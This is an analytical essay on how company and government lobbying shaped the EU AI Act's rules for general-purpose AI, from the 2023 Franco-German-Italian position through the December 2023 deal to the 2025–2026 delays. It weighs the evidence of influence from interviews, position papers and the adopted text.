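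Developers would have had to publish a model card but would at first have faced no penalty for a poor one. The proposal would also have dropped the outside tests and independent audits that the October scheme had planned for the strongest models. It made no exception for large American developers, so OpenAI and Google would have gained from it as much as Mistral.

Italy's part is the least documented. It hosted the Rome meeting, opposed the rules in the working party and signed the paper. Corporate Europe Observatory names no Italian minister or company in its account, and Italy had no model developer as prominent as Mistral or Aleph Alpha. Lobbying by a national start-up might therefore explain the French and German positions, but not the Italian one. The industrial policy shared by the three economics ministries could explain all three positions.

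### Did the start-ups move their governments?

The French government gave industrial policy as its reason. In a speech on 11 December 2023, three days after negotiators reached a deal, Macron warned that Europe could end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented. The joint paper likewise argued that risks arise in the use of AI and that European companies needed room to emerge. The German government told the Bundestag that it wanted rules that would allow AI development in Europe to continue and grow. These are public justifications, and governments may leave out less flattering motives, but they match what the governments were doing at the time.

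ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, six months after France's presidency draft, and made general-purpose AI a matter of economic rivalry with the United States. In 2022, duties on providers would have fallen mainly on American companies, but from April 2023 they would also have fallen on Mistral. France's public investment bank soon joined Mistral's first two funding rounds, for undisclosed amounts, according to Electron Libre's *The BPI's opaque dual investment in Mistral AI*. That gave the government a reason to protect the company even if nobody asked it to. France's position may also have changed less than it appears, since a presidency's draft is not necessarily what its own government wants.

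The arrival of a national champion does not explain Germany's position. Aleph Alpha was founded in 2019 and was already building language models when Germany agreed to the general approach of December 2022, which provided for binding requirements for general-purpose AI. ChatGPT had also changed the debate in Berlin. A justice ministry letter in Bundestag (2023) shows that the Bundestag's digital committee was already questioning the government about the regulation of generative AI in March 2023, before the recorded series of meetings began. In October the government still described the general approach, together with a declaration Germany had attached to it, as the basis of its position. The November joint paper, which initially proposed no sanctions, was clearly weaker. Germany's position therefore shifted during the months when Aleph Alpha was meeting its ministers.

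Lobbying, the Rome meeting and the pressure of the trilogue would each explain the timing equally well. The shared argument does not show who persuaded whom either, because German officials could have reached it without Aleph Alpha. The Commission had based its 2021 proposal on regulating uses, and Microsoft, Google and the US government had all defended that principle in 2022.

Corporate Europe Observatory also cites the companies' satisfaction with the result, though a company can be satisfied with a law that others shaped. Mensch called the final law "perfectly manageable", and Andrulis said that "a lot of work" had brought improvements at the end. Aleph Alpha (2023) was less enthusiastic in its first statement after the deal. It welcomed the compromise "moderately" and said that late changes would probably prevent overregulation in some areas, but still called the requirements demanding.

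The start-ups probably mattered, though less than "tipped the scales" implies. They gave governments that already wanted a domestic AI industry a specific company to defend, and an argument against the tiers from Europeans instead of from Google. It is impossible to tell from a list of appointments whether Paris and Berlin would have fought the tiers without those meetings. The hope that Aleph Alpha would become a German champion did not last. *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that by July 2025 the company had given up building frontier models and was offering business customers services that included fine-tuning other companies' models.

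### Microsoft's investment in Mistral

On 26 February 2024 Microsoft and Mistral announced a partnership in which Microsoft would invest €15 million and Mistral would train and distribute models on Microsoft's servers. Critics of the French position saw the news as awkward because Mistral had presented itself as Europe's alternative to the American companies. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the two companies were already preparing the deal during the AI Act negotiations. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, he reported that many participants had noticed the large American companies lobbying less towards the end, because Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them.

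Mistral's talks with Microsoft overlapped with its lobbying on the AI Act. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, later said that the investment had taken "some months of work" (Bertuzzi, 2024, *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*). The announcement came eleven weeks after the political agreement on the law, so talks lasting three months or more would have begun before the agreement. The French government denied knowing of the deal in advance. If that is true, it did not knowingly defend a partner of Microsoft, but its denial has no bearing on what Mistral knew.

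An overlap in time is not evidence that Mistral lobbied on Microsoft's behalf. Mistral had its own reason to lobby, since it wanted light rules for its own models. The sum was also small for a company that, as O testified, had already raised several hundred million euros before the AI Act, although access to Microsoft's servers and customers may have been worth more than the cash. The two companies had also asked for different things. In October 2023 Microsoft had told governments that it could accept rules for the most capable models, whereas the French, German and Italian paper, which was much closer to Mistral's position, rejected a separate tier for them. If Mistral had been a front for Microsoft, it would more plausibly have argued for what Microsoft wanted. However, Microsoft may have been happy to let others ask for more than it could credibly request itself.

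Green members of the European Parliament asked Commissioners Thierry Breton and Margrethe Vestager to examine whether Microsoft had used Mistral as a front, in breach of the rules on lobbying transparency. No finding on that question is on record. The Commission said it would look at the partnership under competition law, and in May 2024 the British competition authority concluded that the deal did not qualify for a merger investigation. Competition authorities examine whether an investor gains influence over a company, so even a full investigation might not have established whom Mistral was lobbying for. The deputies who questioned O and Mensch under oath in May 2026 did not raise the matter. Mensch told them that the American companies have far more lobbyists in Brussels than Mistral and "win the game" there. If that is true, they are unlikely to have needed Mistral to lobby for them, but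 Mensch had an obvious interest in saying so.

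## Whether lobbying changed the Council's position

The officials who negotiated for the governments should know best whether lobbying changed their minds. João Padeiro interviewed seven of them in Brussels between May and July 2024 for *Lobbying in the European Union's AI Act* (Padeiro, 2024), his master's thesis at ISCTE, a university in Lisbon. He identifies them only by number and region. Three represented southern European countries, two western, one northern and one eastern. He asked them about Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

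### What seven negotiators remembered

All seven interviewees said that position papers were among the companies' main tools. Interviewees 1 and 5 found them helpful because governments often lacked the expertise to work out what a draft rule would mean in practice. Interviewee 2 thought the papers were often lobbying "disguised as information" but still found some of the proposals useful, for instance on biometric identification. Interviewees 3 and 7 complained about the number of papers and said many were repetitive or badly written.

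Four interviewees said the companies first approached many governments and then concentrated on those whose positions were already close to their own. If so, much of the lobbying went to officials who needed little persuading, and counts of meetings would overstate how many minds it changed. The lobbying could still have mattered by giving sympathetic officials arguments and wording to use in the working party.

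The interviewees disagreed about the companies' conduct and about what slowed the negotiations. Interviewee 3 called Google "aggressive" and recalled repeated calls, some to a private number, but found Apple and Amazon more polite. Interviewees 3 and 7 blamed the delay on the volume of lobbying, while interviewees 1 and 5 blamed it on the difficulty of the subject. Padeiro attributes both views to interviewee 4 in different passages.

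Interviewees 1, 2, 4 and 5 said that lobbying had helped to postpone the rules on general-purpose AI. Interviewees 3 and 7 said only that delays in general had given the companies time to prepare. The first four accounts support Schyns, who wrote in early 2023 that the "lobby blitz generated the desired results". Four officials from the negotiating side are better witnesses than a campaign group, but it is uncertain how much they saw themselves. The governments settled on the postponement in 2022, while Padeiro asked about the interviewees' roles only from July 2023 onwards, and then asked in general terms how they were involved in the law. An official who arrived in 2023 would have known of the earlier decision only from colleagues or the press. Padeiro also writes that the Council left the matter to "delegated acts", but the general approach provided for an implementing act.

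The study's design favours finding influence. Padeiro writes that he "assumes the existence and influence of lobbying", and he chose officials who had dealt with the five companies' lobbyists. He asked them which techniques were most effective and how lobbying had shaped the final provisions, but not what else might have shaped them. He left out OpenAI, as well as Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the two European start-ups at the centre of the dispute in late 2023. He prints his questions but no transcripts, and reports that some interviewees were apprehensive about sharing information.

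The Commission proposed the law's risk-based approach in April 2021, before the governments began to negotiate. Padeiro is therefore mistaken, at least for the Council, to credit the approach to the companies, which interviewees 3 and 7 said had jointly advocated it. The companies may have influenced the Commission earlier, but that would be influence on a different institution. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of large corporations, counts 37 industry representatives among the 56 members of an expert group that the Commission set up in 2018.

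Other accounts from inside the Council talks are brief and anonymous. A source with knowledge of the trilogue told Corporate Europe Observatory that Germany increasingly supported the French position, but this does not explain why it did so. Academic work has mostly studied other topics. Loehr's student thesis at Lund University, *Language at the Heart of Lobbying Dynamics* (2022), is a computer analysis of texts from the public consultation on the law, not from the Council. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* summarises a peer-reviewed 2026 study of the industry's influence on laws in general.

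### The deal of December 2023

The postponement did not last, and by November 2023 the trilogue was deadlocked because France, Germany and Italy refused binding rules for foundation models. *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Jascha Bareis, Verfassungsblog, 2023) dates the deadlock to 10 November, and Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the Parliament's negotiators walked out. The governments also faced pressure from the opposite side. On 28 November a group of AI experts warned the German government that a weakened or failed AI Act would be seen as "a historic failure".

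The Council and the Parliament reached agreement on 9 December after three days of talks, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. They put the rules for general-purpose AI in a separate chapter from those for high-risk uses. All providers of general-purpose models have some duties under this chapter. Providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU, must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the models against cyberattack, and test them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave.

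The main test for systemic risk is how much computation was used to train the model. Article 51 of the final law, Regulation 2024/1689, presumes that a model belongs in the upper tier if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary calculations). Computation is only a rough measure of what a model can do, but a provider can estimate it before training ends. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of knowing that it will, and may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the upper tier. One criterion is whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, the provisional figure from the Spanish presidency's note of October 2023.

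In March 2024 Corporate Europe Observatory objected that GPT-4 was the only system in the world above the computation threshold. Even if that was right at the time, a fixed threshold covers more models as developers use more computation, and the Commission can change the figure.

France, Germany and Italy accepted a deal that contained the binding rules they had opposed. They could have blocked the law with one more government on their side, but they may have wanted other parts of the package more. Corporate Europe Observatory reported shortly before the deal that governments were seeking wide exemptions for police and national security and were unlikely to give way on them. It is plausible that the three governments accepted the binding rules in return for these exemptions, but no published record of the final session confirms this. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) notes that the member states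 approved the text unanimously in February 2024.

### The demands compared with the law

The table compares five requests that companies made to governments with the law as adopted in 2024.

| Demand | Who made it | What Regulation 2024/1689 provides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No binding duties on providers of general-purpose AI | Microsoft and BSA in 2022 | Article 53 requires providers to document their models and inform the firms that build on them, with partial exemptions for open-source models | Refused |
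| Duties only for the most capable models | Microsoft in October 2023 | Article 55 keeps the heavier duties for models with systemic risk, but Article 53 also covers the others | Partly met |
| No compulsory outside experts | Microsoft in 2023; the US government asked for less strict independence | Providers may test their models themselves, though the Commission can appoint experts for its own evaluations under Article 92 | Met |
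| No copyright disclosure | Google and Microsoft in 2023; Meta wanted copyright left out of the law | Providers must publish a summary of their training content and have a policy for complying with copyright law | Refused |
| No reporting on environmental impact | Google and Meta in 2023; Microsoft preferred "energy efficiency" | Providers must record a model's known or estimated energy consumption and show it to the authorities on request, but need not publish it | Partly met |

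The companies did best on who checks the models. The scheme of October 2023 would have made outside testing and independent audits routine for the strongest models, but the final law does not. They had the least success with the duties themselves, which the law imposes on Google, Microsoft and Mistral alike. They also failed to keep text out of the transparency rules. Under Article 50, chatbots must generally make clear that they are machines, and providers must mark generated text, images and sound in a way that software can detect.

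The rules on high-risk uses were also disputed. The law lets a provider decide for itself that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, if the system meets one of several conditions. Corporate Europe Observatory calls this a "major win for Big Tech". Microsoft had proposed a looser rule, under which companies would keep these assessments private unless the authorities asked for them, but the law requires the provider to register the system in a public database. The governments' own 2022 drafts also contained an exception, for "purely accessory" systems.

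Campaign groups read the overall result as a defeat. Corporate Europe Observatory writes that the deal deleted most of the binding obligations the Parliament had proposed and left "only a set of transparency rules" for most models. This is broadly right compared with the Parliament's position of June 2023, which would have required every provider of a foundation model to assess and reduce foreseeable risks. The final law requires this only in the upper tier. SOMO goes further and wrongly claims that the codes of conduct favoured by France, Germany and Italy were "the version that prevailed". The three governments had proposed self-regulation without sanctions at first, but the law contains binding duties and allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers can use a code of practice to comply with those duties, but it does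 not replace them.

The result is harder to call a victory for either side when compared with the Council's general approach of 2022. The governments gave up their plan to leave the duties for general-purpose AI to a later implementing act. But that act would have adapted the high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI, and most providers now have lighter duties than those requirements.

### Why a match does not prove influence

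The companies' clearest success was getting outside experts dropped from the text, but lobbying is only one of several possible causes, any of which would have produced the same wording. France, Germany and Italy opposed all binding rules for foundation models, so they had reason to resist audits regardless of what Microsoft wrote. The Parliament's negotiators may also have given up the experts in the last hours to save the rest of the chapter.

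A company can also adjust its request to what it expects to happen. Microsoft accepted duties for the most capable models in October 2023, when the negotiators were already discussing a tiered plan. The law now has two tiers, but part of Microsoft's apparent success could reflect good information rather than influence. Failed demands are also weak evidence that lobbying was ineffective. A company may ask for more than it expects to get, and without the lobbying the governments might have accepted the Parliament's duties in full.

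Events such as the arrival of ChatGPT and the rise of Mistral could also have moved companies and governments in the same direction. Loehr points out that scholars have not agreed on how to measure lobbying success. Comparing texts shows how similar a law is to a request, while interviews such as Padeiro's show what officials believe influenced them or their colleagues. The two methods give the most consistent results for the postponement of 2022, which companies wanted, the Council adopted and four of Padeiro's interviewees attributed to lobbying. Even in that case, the governments had given their own reason, that they wanted to keep the final say.

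### The reopening of the Act in 2025 and 2026

Less than a year after the AI Act entered into force, governments began asking to delay parts of it. Poland, which held the presidency in the first half of 2025, proposed postponing rules whose technical standards were not yet available, according to Bertuzzi's *Poland puts pausing enforcement of the AI Act on EU ministers' table* (2025). The standards matter because providers that follow them can presume they comply with the law. Ministers received the proposal at their 6 June meeting. heise online's *AI Regulation* reports that a Czech deputy minister, Jan Kavalírek, called for a two-year delay to some parts, and that the German digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, was open to later deadlines because the standards were late.

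In the second half of the year, the Danish presidency continued to press for a pause. But some governments wanted any pause to be "limited and targeted", according to a civil society organisation cited in Agence Europe's *Danish presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*. At a summit in Berlin on 18 November, France and Germany backed a one-year delay for the high-risk rules (Brandstätter, 2025, *12-month delay for EU AI Act's high-risk regime*). The French digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, gave an economic reason: "We simply cannot afford to hinder our companies' ability to innovate" (Armangau and Genovese, 2025, *France and Germany support simplification push for digital rules*). The Commission presented its amendments on 19 November as part of a package known as the digital omnibus.

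#### Pressure from companies and the United States

Industry's role is unusually visible in the Polish presidency's proposals. The presidency gathered recommendations from stakeholders and passed on those that were "most frequently raised and broadly supported", according to its note to ministers (Council of the EU, 2025). The law firm Pinsent Masons says the proposals came from industry input. This is better evidence that companies' input reached a Council document than any match between a lobbying paper and the 2024 law, because the presidency itself described the input as its source. However, the note only invited action, since the Council cannot amend a law without a proposal from the Commission.

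Companies also pressed governments through public statements. On the day of the June meeting, the US Chamber of Commerce wrote that it "strongly supports the delay" (Helzer and Torres, 2025). CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, also asked for a suspension. The idea was already gaining support in Poland, the Czech Republic and Germany, according to Stieffatre in *AI Act CCIA Europe calls for temporary suspension of implementation of regulation*. These statements show that industry and several governments wanted the same thing, but not who persuaded whom.

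The US government also pressed other governments publicly. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned them that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry" (DLA Piper, 2025). The Trump administration has also threatened trade retaliation over EU digital laws, according to SOMO. Much of the more specific pressure went to the Commission. For example, the US mission to the EU objected in a letter to the draft code of practice for general-purpose AI (Kroet, 2025). None of these accounts identifies a government that asked for a delay because the US wanted one.

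The missing standards gave governments a reason that did not depend on lobbying. According to Marcelin's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), written for the European Parliament's research service, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard appeared only in October 2026. Companies also take part in this work, however, and a participant in standard-setting told Corporate Europe Observatory in 2023 that large technology companies were leading much of it. That is one anonymous account, and it does not suggest that anybody delayed the standards on purpose.

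#### What the governments adopted

The Council agreed its position on 13 March 2026, reached a deal with the Parliament on 7 May and adopted the new regulation on 29 June. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This sixteen-month delay is longer than the one France and Germany had publicly supported. The rules for high-risk AI built into products such as toys and lifts will apply from 2 August 2028. Machinery received a larger concession because the AI Act no longer applies to it directly, and the Commission can instead set requirements under the separate law on machinery.

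The governments did not accept every relaxation. With the Parliament, they restored the duty to register systems that a provider considers exempt from the high-risk rules, which Microsoft had hoped to avoid in 2023. They also banned AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. The delay did not affect the chapter on general-purpose AI, which has applied since August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce that chapter since August 2026. The duties that caused the most lobbying in 2023 are therefore in force in late 2026, while most of the high-risk rules are not.

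SOMO had described the Commission's proposal as proof that lobbying after the law's adoption had "borne fruit". The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who considers the AI Act excessive, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and mainly delay the rules. Her criticism fits the rules for stand-alone systems, which remain largely intact but apply later, but the exemption for machinery is more than cosmetic.

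SOMO invited companies and lobby groups to respond to its findings, and the replies it prints are mainly about other EU digital laws. None is from Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta or Microsoft. Allied for Startups denied that its sponsors influence its positions. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that receives money from several of these companies, called the suggestion that it would have reached other conclusions without that money "reductive, intellectually insulting nonsense". SOMO replies that companies would not pay for such research if they expected nothing from it. Both claims can be true, because a company can choose to fund people who already agree with it. Padeiro's interviewees similarly said that the companies chose which governments to lobby.
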